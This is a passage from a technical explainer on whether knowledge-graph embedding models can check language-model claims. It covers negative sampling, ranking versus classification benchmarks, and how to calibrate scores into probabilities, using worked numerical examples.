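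Ali and colleagues say that the chance of drawing a false negative (a synthetic negative that is true) is usually low. That seems right for an average draw, but a checker is often used on triples missing from the graph, and the true ones among these can be used as negatives in training.

The simplest remedy researchers have tried is to choose carefully which end of the triple to replace. In a birthplace triple, replacing the city is much more likely to produce a false triple than replacing the person, because a person has one birthplace but a city has many natives. Bernoulli sampling makes this choice automatically. If the average city in the graph has 20 recorded natives, it replaces the city 20 times out of 21.

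A second approach, the local closed-world assumption, treats missing answers as false only if the graph has an answer for that head and relation. Nickel and colleagues note that this is valid for "born in" but not for "starred in", since a graph may list only some of an actor's films. If training also replaced only tails, Lorentsen's birthplace would never be used as a negative.

Moon's method draws fewer negatives for queries with many recorded answers. It reduced false negatives by over 90% compared with drawing a fixed number. Part of that reduction presumably comes from drawing fewer negatives overall. The count of false negatives includes only facts held back for the test set, not facts missing from the graph altogether.

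Other methods use the model's scores to identify negatives that are probably true. DeMix, which Moon describes, mixes these with the recorded triples instead of treating them as negatives. This can only help with true triples that the model already scores as plausible. A surprising fact, such as a Norwegian scientist's birth in Buenos Aires, would still be treated as a negative.

Self-adversarial weighting, a popular technique for making training more efficient, may worsen the problem. It gives the most weight to the highest-scoring negatives because they are the hardest for the model to distinguish from recorded triples, but these are also the negatives most likely to be true. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that prefer high-ranking candidates, and says that methods using additional information about meaning cannot fully eliminate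 false negatives either.

More selective methods can also run out of candidate negatives. *PyKEEN-NSX* (2026) measured how often this happens for several methods. One method found fewer than forty negatives for 99% of the triples in the ARCO20 dataset, so it filled the gaps with random corruption and gave about the same results as random corruption alone.

The most direct solution is to record which statements are false. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (2025) describes a system that trains one model on positive statements and another on explicit negative ones, and uses each model's scores to select corrupted triples for the other. The system needs a graph with negative statements, and most graphs have few or none.

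False negatives do not necessarily ruin the ranking. In the experiment with US presidents, the deleted party memberships were zeros in the array, but RESCAL still ranked the parties much better than chance. The vectors have to fit many triples at once, so the influence of similar entities can outweigh one wrong zero. A true triple may still score lower than it should, which matters more when a checker compares single scores with a threshold than when a program ranks candidates.

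### What the score measures

A plausibility score measures how well a triple fits the patterns the model has learned from the recorded graph. The formula does not take a source or document as input, so the claim that Lorentsen was born in Bergen gets the same score whether it comes from a careful biographer or a language model that is guessing.

The score also isn't tied to a date, because a triple has no field for one. Nickel and colleagues use Google as an example. If a graph lists both Eric Schmidt and Larry Page as Google's chief executive, training raises the scores of both triples.

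The score also doesn't usually show how much data the model had about an entity, such as whether a scientist appeared in three triples or 3,000. Ali and colleagues describe one exception, KG2E, which represents each entity as a probability distribution instead of a point, so that a wider spread can express greater uncertainty.

Most embedding models also do not enforce the rule that a person is born in only one city. They can give high scores to Oslo, Bergen and Trondheim as the birthplace of the same person. If the graph recorded that Lorentsen was born in Trondheim, the score for Bergen could still be high, but a simple lookup would reveal the conflict.

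Patterns in the graph can differ from patterns in the world. In 2015, Nickel and colleagues counted 10,306 male and 7,586 female American actors on Wikipedia, but only 77 male Nigerian actors and no female ones, although Nigeria had the world's second-largest film industry. A model trained on a graph built from Wikipedia would have had little basis for scoring claims about a Nigerian actress, and a low score would have reflected Wikipedia's coverage more than whether the claim was true.

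### Predictable facts and arbitrary facts

Some facts follow almost automatically from others. If the graph records that Leonard Nimoy was born in Boston and that Boston is in the United States, he was born in the United States. His citizenship is also easy to predict, though less certain. A person born in a city tends to have the nationality of the country that contains it, a rule that Yang and colleagues extracted from the vectors and matrices of their trained models. Trouillon and colleagues point out that someone born in Athens is not always Greek. A low score for a claim about nationality can therefore be informative if the birthplace is in the graph.

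Other facts are only partly predictable. Nickel and colleagues list rules for predicting a person's college that another kind of link-prediction method learned from Freebase. Guessing that a person attended the same college as a sibling had a precision of 55%, but it found only 2% of the correct answers, presumably because Freebase rarely recorded a sibling's education. Guessing that a person attended the same college as someone born in the same city found 38% of the correct answers, with a precision of 10%. These rules can help list candidates, but a claim that breaks them may easily be true.

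A model can store facts without being able to predict similar ones. Trouillon and colleagues show that ComplEx can represent any number of married couples with vectors of only six complex numbers. But this does not help it predict an unrecorded marriage unless the graph contains other relevant facts, such as a child the two people share.

An exact birthplace is harder to infer from other facts. Birthplace predicts nationality much more reliably than nationality predicts birthplace, because a country has many cities. Suppose 30% of the Norwegian scientists with a recorded birthplace were born in Oslo and 10% in Bergen. Nothing else in Lorentsen's entry points to Bergen, so a well-trained model should score Oslo higher. If she was born in Bergen, the false claim that she was born in Oslo would score higher than the true one.

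## How well scores separate true claims from plausible false ones

Suppose Hedda Lorentsen was born in Bergen, and an embedding model ranks Bergen second among her possible birthplaces, behind Oslo. This is a good result by the usual standards of link prediction. The ranking is less useful for checking whether the claim about Bergen is true, because a wrong city could just as easily have come second.

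### Ranking answers and judging claims

The standard test hides some recorded triples during training and turns each one into a query, such as (Marie Curie, born in, ?). The link-prediction model scores every entity as a possible answer. Before ranking them, the software removes any other answers that the graph records, so the model isn't penalized for scoring those above the hidden one. The hidden answer's reciprocal rank is 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all queries, so ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.53.

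Every query in this test has a right answer, and the model only ranks the candidate answers. A checker also needs a threshold for whether an answer is good enough. Even if a model ranks the answers to two queries perfectly, no single threshold works for both when the right answer to one scores 2 and a wrong answer to the other scores 5.

In *Ranking vs. Classifying*, Speranskaya, Schmitt and Roth (2021) tested models on both tasks. They deleted 1,000 entities from a set of Freebase triples, which left some queries with no right answer, and added nonsensical queries such as (Albert Einstein, has capital, ?). Half of the final queries had no right answer. ComplEx had an MRR of 0.293, close to the best score of 0.321, from a neural network called ConvE. But with one threshold for all relations, ComplEx's F1 score was only 0.021, and ConvE accepted six countries, including France and Canada,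 as places whose currency is Meryl Streep. A separate threshold for each relation raised ComplEx's F1 score to about 0.19.

These F1 scores probably understate how well the models would work as checkers. Each query has 13,541 candidate answers, so a model that wrongly accepts one candidate in a thousand makes about 14 mistakes per query. A checker only has to reject the wrong answers that a language model gives.

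Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2020), in *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models*, found a similar mismatch on two small graphs that record every true fact, so missing facts can't explain it. The models had an MRR of about 0.8 and always ranked the right answer in the top ten. The researchers then tested the models on the true triples mixed with the highest-scoring false ones. On the family-relationship graph, RotatE, which represents relations as rotations, labelled only 10.6% of the triples correctly. It accepted 97% of the true triples but also nearly all of the false ones, which far outnumbered them.

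Some queries are also much easier than others because the training data contains a very similar triple. In YAGO3-10, a popular test set, 63% of the test triples use the relation "is affiliated to" or "plays for". For 81% of these, the training data has the other relation between the same two entities. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of about 0.95 on such triples, compared with 0.47 at best on the whole test set.

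*Are Missing Links Predictable?* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of queries that are too easy and too hard. In the easy query, the missing answer is a month in which to travel to Zurich, and the training data already lists the other eleven. In the hard query, the missing answer is Florida, the location of a man named David. The related training triples record only that he was born in Atlanta and is American, so even a person could not work it out.

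### Rankings when true answers are unrecorded

Ranking tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) trained a model on Freebase triples and asked which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test data listed two answers, swimming and sailing. The model gave both a rank of 5, so the reciprocal rank was 20%.

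The four answers above them were water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, which were all in the 1956 Olympics, though the graph didn't record this. The researchers checked the model's top 30 answers and found canoe sprint and cycling as well. Once they added all six missing answers, swimming, sailing and the four sports above them all had rank 1, because the software removes other known answers before it ranks each one. Canoe sprint ranked third and cycling fourth. The average reciprocal rank over the eight answers is (6 × 1 + 1/3 + 1/4)/8, or 82%. This could be slightly too high, since any true answers below the top 30 would lower the average.

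Yang and colleagues also worked out how missing answers affect the MRR in general. Suppose a query has N true answers outside the training data, the graph lacks a share β of them, and the model recognises each true answer with probability ℓ. If the model is equally likely to recognise recorded and unrecorded answers, and puts those it recognises first in random order, the expected MRR is approximately

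(ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1)).

If a question has 43 true answers and the graph lacks 35% of them, a model that recognises 70% of true answers gets a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of about 0.19, while a perfect model gets about 0.22. A much better model therefore scores only slightly higher, and chance can hide the difference. On an artificial family tree with 192,532 facts, where the number of missing facts was controlled, the weaker of two models sometimes had the higher MRR.

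A low MRR is therefore not good evidence that a model would be a poor checker. Unrecorded true answers are mainly a problem for queries with many answers. A person has one birthplace, so if the graph records it, no true answer is missing. But tests usually run each triple in both directions, and the query for people born in Bergen may have many unrecorded answers.

### Triple classification with easy and hard negatives

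Triple classification is closer to what a checker does, because the model scores one triple at a time and a threshold turns the score into a true or false label. Researchers usually choose a threshold for each relation to maximize accuracy on a separate set of labelled triples.

Researchers have usually made false triples by random replacement, still the most common method according to *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023). Many of these triples, like (Marie Curie, born in, Academy Award), are easy to reject because they contain an entity of the wrong type.

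*CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020) tests how well embedding models separate true triples from plausible false ones. Safavi and Koutra built the test sets from Wikidata and used embedding models to find candidates for the false triples. Each candidate had to be among a model's top ten answers, have a tail of the right type, and be missing from the graph. They then checked the candidates by hand and kept only false ones, such as (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, conductor) and (Senegal, part of, Middle East). The table gives the range of accuracy for five embedding models, including RESCAL, TransE, ComplEx and TuckER. Half of the test triples were true, so guessing would give 50%.

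| How the false triples were made | Accuracy on CoDEx-S (2,034 entities) | Accuracy on CoDEx-M (17,050 entities) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tail | 97.2–97.5% | 97.7–98.6% |
| Random tail, with common tails more likely | 91.6–92.7% | 92.0–93.4% |
| Hard negatives | 82.9–84.3% | 79.7–82.6% |

On the larger graph, the error rate rose from about 2% to nearly 20%. Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain most of this increase. Two other people labelled a sample of 100 candidates, and on average their labels agreed with Safavi and Koutra's 89.5% of the time. In most of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had labelled the triple true and the other person had labelled it false, which suggests that the researchers were cautious about calling a triple false.

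Pezeshkpour and colleagues built a harder test, YAGO3-TC. They took 1,000 triples from YAGO3-10 and used RotatE and TuckER to find the ten highest-scoring heads and ten highest-scoring tails for each. After removing duplicates, they had 28,364 triples, of which only 2,976 were true. They labeled some automatically, for example when a relation allows only one answer, and paid people to look up the rest.

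With thresholds set using random negatives, DistMult labelled 29.4% of these triples correctly, RotatE 27.0% and TuckER 63.3%. With thresholds set on labelled triples of the same kind, accuracy rose to between 80% and 89%, still below the 89.5% that labelling every triple false would have given. RotatE reached 88.6% by rejecting nearly every triple, including 87% of the true ones.

A fairer measure, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is how often a randomly chosen true triple scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 50%. For the scores used with the original thresholds, the figures were 61% for DistMult, 58% for RotatE and 64% for TuckER. A rule that only checked whether the head and tail had suitable types got 61%.

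These results are worse than a checker should normally expect. RotatE and TuckER were used to choose the candidates, so the test concentrates on triples that at least one of them scored highly. *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective* (2022) notes that only two models supplied candidates. But DistMult did no better, even though it was not used to choose them.

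Some false triples score highly even though they contain an entity of the wrong type. In another test, Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced an entity in each true triple with the highest-scoring entity of a different type. With thresholds set using random negatives, DistMult's accuracy on one Freebase test set fell from 95.2% to 47.6%. A checker could catch many of these errors with a separate rule about types, but that rule would miss a wrong city given as a birthplace.

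### False triples that the graph cannot rule out

A false claim may conflict with what the graph records, or the graph may contain nothing relevant to it. Cao and colleagues built InferWiki, a test set drawn from Wikidata that separates these cases. They generated triples using rules learned from Wikidata. Wikidata did not contain 4,053 of these triples, and people labelled each of those true, false or unknown.

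One example of a false triple gives a man's birthplace as Baton, but the training data records that his sibling was born in Rome. This makes Rome likely, though siblings are often born in different cities. A triple is called unknown if it is incorrect but the training data gives no sign of this. If the claim that Lorentsen was born in Bergen is false, it is unknown in this sense, because nothing in her entry points to another city.

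The label "unknown" is narrower than a checker's verdict of "undetermined", which also covers true claims that the graph cannot settle. However, annotators were instructed to mark a triple incorrect if they could find no evidence for it, so some of the "unknown" triples may be true.

On the smaller version of InferWiki, accuracy ranged from 79.6% for TransE to 89.7% for ConvE when unknown triples counted as false. Random negatives were easy to classify, but the models made many more mistakes on the triples that people had labelled, most of which were unknown. When the models had to classify triples as true, false or unknown, accuracy ranged from 70.9% for TuckER to 80.3% for ConvE. Some drop is expected with a third label. The method was also simple, with two thresholds for each relation, one between false and unknown and one between unknown and true. The results depended heavily on these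 thresholds, and the worst choices gave F1 scores of only about 10%.

People also found the distinction difficult. In a sample of 300 triples, they agreed with the dataset's labels 84.3% of the time. Cao and colleagues examined 100 disagreements and found that people had preferred "unknown" in 85% of them.

### Whether language models' errors are hard negatives

A language model's errors probably resemble hard negatives more than random ones. A model that gets Lorentsen's birthplace wrong will probably still name a city, most likely a Norwegian one. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, but each was a date, which is the right type of answer. If most errors are like this, the 97% accuracy on random negatives is very weak evidence of how well a checker would work.

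This is still an inference, because three answers from one model are not much evidence and the false triples in CoDEx, YAGO3-TC and InferWiki did not come from language models' answers. The hard negatives in CoDEx may be harder to detect than a language model's mistakes, because they were among the embedding models' own top answers. A language model learns from text and may make mistakes that an embedding model scores low. In that case, a checker's accuracy could be closer to the 92% or 93% that the CoDEx models reached on false triples made by picking common tails more often.

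Accuracy could also be lower than on CoDEx. Its hard negatives change only the tail, but a language model may get the relation wrong, for example by giving the city where someone died as their birthplace. The two entities are then closely connected, and the link prediction model has to tell two similar relations apart. A checker may also have no labelled errors to set its thresholds with. The YAGO3-TC results show how badly thresholds based on random negatives can work when the false triples are harder.

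All three test sets date from 2020 or 2021, and newer link-prediction models may do better on them. Testing a checker properly would require a large sample of true and false claims from current language models. Results should be reported separately for each relation, because an average could obscure the difference between good performance on nationalities and poor performance on birthplaces.

### Common answers and obscure entities

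Embedding models tend to do well when the right answer is common. Safavi and Koutra compared them with a rule that ranks tails by how often they appear with a relation, using no other information about the head. On FB15k-237, a widely used set of Freebase triples, the rule had an MRR of 0.236 and the best embedding model had 0.356. For nearly 40% of the test triples, the embedding model improved on the rule by less than five percentage points, and for 15% it did the same or worse.

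This is partly because some relations in FB15k-237 have very uneven answers. For example, 78% of its gender triples have "male" as the tail. On CoDEx-M, where few relations are so uneven, the rule's MRR was 0.135, compared with 0.337 for the best embedding model. The models had therefore learned much more than which answers are common.

Common answers can still mislead a checker. In the CoDEx experiments, accuracy fell by about five percentage points when random replacement favoured common tails. A wrong guess that Lorentsen was born in Oslo may score well because Oslo is a common answer, while a true claim naming a small town may score badly because the town is rare. If language models also tend to guess common answers, the checker would be most likely to accept the errors they make most often.

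Test results also come mainly from well-connected entities. Safavi and Koutra built the three versions of CoDEx from entities with at least 15, 10 or 5 connections to other entities in the same version. Lorentsen, with three triples, would not be in any of them. InferWiki starts from the 120,000 entities that appear most often in Wikidata. The reported accuracies may therefore be too high for obscure people, and language models are also more likely to make mistakes about them.

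A checker could try to identify the parts of the graph where its scores are unreliable. Egger, Ma and colleagues, in *ReliK*, propose a measure for this that uses only the scores of a trained model. It compares a triple with all unrecorded triples that have the same head, whatever their relation and tail, and then with all unrecorded triples that have the same tail. The reliability of the triple is

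½ × (1/head rank + 1/tail rank).

If a triple scores lower than three unrecorded triples with the same head and one unrecorded triple with the same tail, its head rank is 4 and its tail rank is 2. Its ReliK score is then ½ × (1/4 + 1/2) = 0.375, out of a maximum of 1. The ReliK score of a group of triples is the average of their individual scores.

Egger and colleagues tested whether ReliK could predict a model's accuracy in different parts of a graph. They drew 100 random groups of 100 entities from CoDEx-L, the largest version of CoDEx. The correlation between ReliK and triple classification accuracy was 0.63 for TransE and 0.60 for DistMult, but only 0.31 for ConvE and close to zero for ComplEx and PairRE. The researchers say that in the unclear cases the accuracies were too similar to tell the groups apart. That may be right, but ReliK still wasn't useful for predicting where those models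 would be less accurate.

ReliK does not rate entities directly, but a checker could average it over an entity's recorded triples. If Lorentsen's profession, nationality and employer all ranked poorly, the model would not have learned even the recorded facts about her, and a checker would have little reason to trust its score for her birthplace. Good ranks would be less informative, because the model trained on those triples and may have memorised them.

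ReliK can also be calculated for the claim itself, but it then depends on the same scores as the checker, so a false claim that scores higher than its alternatives gets a high reliability. Among 23,324 hand-labelled predictions that rules had made from the YAGO2 graph, true ones had a higher average ReliK than false ones, so the measure does seem to carry some information about truth.

### Checkers that use paths or text

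Methods that follow paths through a graph also have difficulty with plausible errors. The path-based checker of Ciampaglia and colleagues did well in testing, but many of the false statements in the test were easy to reject.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested a later path-based method on YAGO3-TC. Unlike the method of Ciampaglia and colleagues, it takes the relation into account by learning which patterns of connections between two entities make that relation likely. It scored a true triple above a false one 60% of the time, about as often as the embedding models did, using about 50,000 learned numbers compared with 123 million for RotatE.

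Rules can also compete with embedding models at ranking. On the smaller version of InferWiki, the rule-learning program AnyBURL put the right answer first 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the best embedding models. Cao and colleagues warn that the comparison may favour AnyBURL because they used it to build the test set. They did not test AnyBURL on triple classification. Rules and paths are also useful because a checker can show them to the user. Someone who sees that a birthplace was rejected because a sibling was born elsewhere can judge how weak that reason is.

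Cui tested GenVer, which writes a sentence for each triple, on the 2, 4, 8 or 16 most common relations in FB15k. The false triples came from randomly replacing an entity or relation. The accuracy of GenVer's classifier, which uses the language model BERT, ranged from 88.6% to 91.5%.

It had the highest accuracy on all four versions, beating the next best method by 0.03 to 2.8 percentage points. Cui did not measure how much the results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The generated sentences did not always help much. On the version with eight relations, they raised BERT's accuracy from 88.53% to 88.56%.

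Because the negatives were random, the test also doesn't show how well GenVer would detect plausible errors. One false triple it rejected had a person, Bruce Cohen, in place of a film. Cui points out that such mismatches may make the test easier.

GenVer also made some very confident mistakes. It gave a score of 0.02 to a triple listing France as a release region for the film *Wild at Heart*, although the dataset labels the triple true. For the film *The Grudge* and Buenos Aires, it generated an unrelated sentence about a song and gave the triple 0.9998. The dataset labels this triple false only because it was made by random replacement and is not in the graph. *The Grudge* may well have been released in Buenos Aires, in which case GenVer's high score was correct, even though the sentence it generated was irrelevant, and the test counted it as an error.

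## Turning scores into probabilities

A score between 0 and 1, such as GenVer's 0.02 or 0.9998, isn't necessarily a probability, because a formula can map any number into that range. Embedding models usually use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns a plausibility score of 3 into 0.95, 0 into 0.5 and −1.5 into 0.18. The 0.95 is a probability of truth only if about 95% of the triples that score 3 are true. The sigmoid can't ensure this, because its only input is the score.

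TransE scores are negative distances, so they never exceed 0, and the sigmoid never exceeds 0.5, even for a triple that fits perfectly. *BLADE* (Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by subtracting the distance from a learned margin, so that a distance smaller than the margin gives a positive score.

The sigmoid makes more sense for a model trained with logistic loss, because training pulls its result towards the share of recorded triples among those it sees. A model that had learned only this share would give every triple a probability of about 1/21, or 0.05, if it was trained with 20 synthetic negatives for each recorded triple, and 0.5 if it was trained with one. Researchers choose the number of negatives to make training work well, and it has no connection to the share of true claims in a language model's answers. *A Closer Look at Probability Calibration of Knowledge Graph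 Embedding* (2023) concludes that formulas of this kind are ineffective in most cases.

Calibration is a separate step after training. It uses labelled triples to learn how often a triple with a given score is true, and it does not change the vectors.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a checker gives probabilities to 40 claims, and someone then looks up which are true.

| Probability given | Claims | True claims | Share true |
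|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |

A **reliability diagram** plots the last column against the first. A well-calibrated checker's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.6 is on it, but the points for 0.9 and 0.2 are below it because fewer claims were true than the probabilities implied. Real probabilities rarely repeat exactly, so software groups them into ranges, such as 0.8 to 0.9.

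*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram does not show how many cases each point represents. This matters for small groups. Even if 0.9 were the correct probability for each of ten claims, seven or fewer would be true about 7% of the time.

The **expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average gap between the two columns, weighted by the number of claims. In the example it is (10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0 + 20 × 0.1)/40 = 0.1, so the probabilities are wrong by ten percentage points on average.

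The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between each claim's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A true claim with a probability of 0.9 has a squared difference of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and a false claim with the same probability has one of 0.9² = 0.81. The average over all 40 claims is 0.1725.

A low ECE does not make a checker useful. Of the 40 claims, 15 are true, so a checker that gave every claim 0.375 would have an ECE of 0 without distinguishing true claims from false ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith et al., 2025) makes the same point about forecasts that never vary. The Brier score does penalise this checker, which would score 0.234.

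But the Brier score has the opposite weakness. The scikit-learn software guide *Probability calibration* explains that the score mixes calibration with the ability to separate true cases from false ones. If the checker in the table replaced 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.2 with 0.1, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would only fall from 0.1725 to 0.1575. Most of the score comes from groups that contain both true and false claims, which calibration can't separate.

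### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling

All three methods need labelled triples that were not in the training data. A model usually scores its training triples better than unseen ones, so calibrating on them would produce probabilities that are too extreme.

**Platt scaling** converts a score s into a probability with an adjusted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)). The embedding model scores the labelled triples, and software then finds the a and b that give the true triples high probabilities and the false ones low. Suppose it finds a = 1.5 and b = 9 for TransE. A score of −6 then becomes 0.5, −5 becomes 0.82 and −7 becomes 0.18. Changing b moves the dividing line, and a sets how quickly the probability changes around it. Platt scaling can work with few labels because it learns only two numbers, but it assumes that the relationship between score and truth has this S shape.

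**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labelled triples by score, with each true triple labelled 1 and each false one 0. Suppose the labels of six triples, from lowest score to highest, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The result is a step function, and a new triple gets the probability of the step its score falls on.

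The staircase can take any rising shape, but the example shows that triples with different scores can get the same probability, and that the top step can have a probability of 1 based on just two triples. According to the scikit-learn guide, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better when there are more than about 1,000 labelled cases.

**Temperature scaling** divides every score by one number, T, before applying the softmax. With T = 3, scores of 3 and −1.5 become 1 and −0.5, and their shares change from 0.989 and 0.011 to 0.82 and 0.18. The order of the candidates stays the same. Guo and colleagues found that this method worked best on image classifiers, reducing one network's ECE on a 100-class task from 16.5% to 1.3%.

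Temperature scaling is less suitable for a single claim scored by TransE. Dividing a negative score s by the temperature T leaves it negative, so applying a sigmoid to s/T still can't give a probability above 0.5. Platt scaling avoids this because its intercept b can shift the scores.

### An experiment with labelled false triples

*Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (Tabacof and Costabello, 2019) tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on three datasets that include labelled false triples. WN11 comes from WordNet, a database of word meanings. FB13 contains Freebase facts about famous people, and YAGO39K covers people, events, places and sports teams. Half of the labelled triples in each dataset are true, so giving every triple a probability of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25.

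They used TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and HolE, which combines the head and tail vectors by circular correlation. They calibrated each model once with the labelled false triples and once with synthetic negatives. The table gives the Brier scores before calibration and after isotonic regression with synthetic negatives.

| Model | WN11 | FB13 | YAGO39K |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.443 → 0.088 | 0.446 → 0.141 | 0.363 → 0.110 |
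| DistMult | 0.488 → 0.208 | 0.473 → 0.192 | 0.284 → 0.089 |
| ComplEx | 0.490 → 0.228 | 0.481 → 0.189 | 0.264 → 0.095 |
| HolE | 0.474 → 0.236 | 0.452 → 0.263 | 0.345 → 0.162 |

Before calibration, every model did worse than a checker that gives every triple a probability of 0.5. TransE's Brier score of 0.443 on WN11 was close to the 0.5 that a checker would get by giving every triple a probability of 0. Tabacof and Costabello's thresholds for WN11 help explain this. The raw scores that best separated true from false triples ranged from about −5.5 to −6.9, depending on the relation, and a sigmoid turns a score of −6 into a probability of 0.0025.

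Calibration with labelled false triples reduced TransE's score on WN11 to 0.089 with Platt scaling and 0.087 with isotonic regression. Synthetic negatives worked almost as well, giving 0.092 and 0.088. On the other datasets, the labelled triples had a clearer advantage. Synthetic negatives may have worked well partly because they resembled the labelled false triples, which in such test sets are usually also made by random replacement.

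The table also shows that calibration can do little for a model that separates true and false triples badly. ComplEx on WN11 scored 0.228 after calibration, barely better than always predicting 0.5, and its accuracy was about 62%. HolE's calibrated score of 0.263 on FB13 was worse than that constant prediction's, although Tabacof and Costabello say that all their calibrated results beat it.

The loss function mattered more than the embedding model or calibration method. On WN11, TransE's calibrated Brier score was about 0.09 with a self-adversarial loss and about 0.2 with a margin loss. Good ranking did not guarantee good calibration. On YAGO39K, TransE had an MRR of 0.371 with the margin loss and 0.169 with the self-adversarial loss, but its Brier score was better with the self-adversarial loss.

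Calibration also gives a checker a natural threshold of 0.5 for accepting triples. With this threshold, TransE labelled about 89% of the WN11 triples correctly, compared with 50.7% before calibration and 88.2% with a separate raw-score threshold for each relation. But on FB13, ComplEx reached only 72% to 74%, compared with 84% with separate thresholds. One curve for all relations can't correct for a relation whose true triples tend to score lower than those of other relations. A checker could fit one curve per relation, but it would need enough labels for each.

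Tabacof and Costabello set thresholds for seven relations in FB13, including nationality, profession and religion. FB13 also contains birthplaces, but they set no threshold for that relation, so their thresholds don't cover claims such as Hedda Lorentsen's.

### The base rate in the weights

Calibration with synthetic negatives requires deciding what share of the triples should count as true, a question that is easy to overlook with labelled data. Software can generate 1 or 100 negatives for each recorded triple, and the fitted probabilities would change with that number. Tabacof and Costabello solve this by weighting the triples. Let P be the number of recorded triples and η the number of negatives for each, so that there are N = ηP negatives. Let α be the base rate, the share of true triples in the population the checker will judge.

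Each recorded triple gets a weight of η, so together they weigh ηP = N. Each negative gets a weight of 1/α − 1, so together they weigh N(1/α − 1). The recorded triples' share of the total weight is

N / (N + N(1/α − 1)) = N / (N/α) = α.

For example, 100 recorded triples with 20 negatives each make 2,000 negatives. If each recorded triple has a weight of 20, together they weigh 2,000. For a base rate of 50%, each negative has a weight of 1, so the negatives also weigh 2,000. For 20%, each negative has a weight of 4, so the negatives weigh 8,000 and the recorded triples make up 2,000 of the total 10,000. For 95%, each negative has a weight of about 0.053.

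The number of negatives no longer affects the balance, but the user has to supply the base rate, α. Tabacof and Costabello state that no one can calibrate a model without a base rate. A labelled dataset supplies one without anyone choosing it. For example, the 50% base rate in WN11 reflects how its creators built the test.

They also tried base rates from 5% to 95% on two other datasets, under the closed-world assumption. The calibrated probabilities always had a much lower error than giving every triple the base rate. But they tested each model at the base rate they had calibrated it for, so the experiment does not measure the harm from choosing the wrong base rate.

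### Moving to another base rate

Simple arithmetic shows how large that harm can be. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. If π₀ is the base rate used for calibration and π the base rate among the claims to be checked, then

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

At a 50% base rate, the divisor is 1. If 95% of the new claims are true, the multiplier is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so odds of 4 become 76, a probability of 76/77, or about 0.99. If only 20% are true, the multiplier is 0.25, so the odds become 1 and the probability falls to 0.5.

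| Probability at a 50% base rate | If 20% of claims are true | If 80% are true | If 95% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The bottom row matters most for a checker. Suppose a link-prediction model calibrated on equal numbers of true and false triples gives the claim that Lorentsen was born in Bergen a probability of 0.2. If 95% of the language model's claims are true, the probability that this one is true is 0.83, even though 0.2 looks like good evidence of an error.

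The 95% base rate may not be right for her. A language model may be right about 95% of all the facts it gives but only half of the birthplaces of little-known scientists, in which case the probability that its answer is true stays at 0.2. The base rate should come from claims that resemble the one being checked, but a narrower group takes more work to measure. If people check 200 claims and find 190 true, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A base rate of 92% would raise the 0.2 to 0.74, and 98% would raise it to 0.92.

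The formula also assumes that scores have the same distribution among true claims in both populations, and the same distribution among false ones, so that only the proportions of true and false claims differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses the example of a disease outbreak, when a classifier's diagnoses should change because the disease has become more common. The assumption is reasonable if the disease produces the same symptoms as before.

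Calibrating on synthetic negatives is much more doubtful for a fact checker, because a language model's false claims probably differ from them. Suppose 40% of true triples and 10% of random false ones score in a certain range. At a 50% base rate, a triple in that range has a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 of being true. If 30% of a language model's false claims fall in the same range, the correct figure is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) = 0.57. Changing the base rate doesn't fix this in general, because the correction would differ from one range of scores to another. The remedy is to calibrate on labelled claims from the language model itself.

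Shihab and colleagues warn that calibration on random negatives may not hold for plausible ones, and they claim good calibration only for the kinds of triples they tested. On FB15k-237, their model did better than RotatE with temperature scaling, with an ECE of 0.018 versus 0.082 and a Brier score of 0.061 versus 0.142. They report that the advantage over other calibration methods persisted on a second set of plausible false triples.

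However, part of the improvement came from a language model. LLaMA-3-70B rated the plausibility of 20,000 to 60,000 triples per dataset, and a small model trained on its ratings guided the training of the embedding model. Without that guidance, the ECE was 0.049, slightly worse than the 0.045 from averaging several RotatE models. The language model is not used after training, but a checker built this way would still be less independent of language models.

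### How many flags are right

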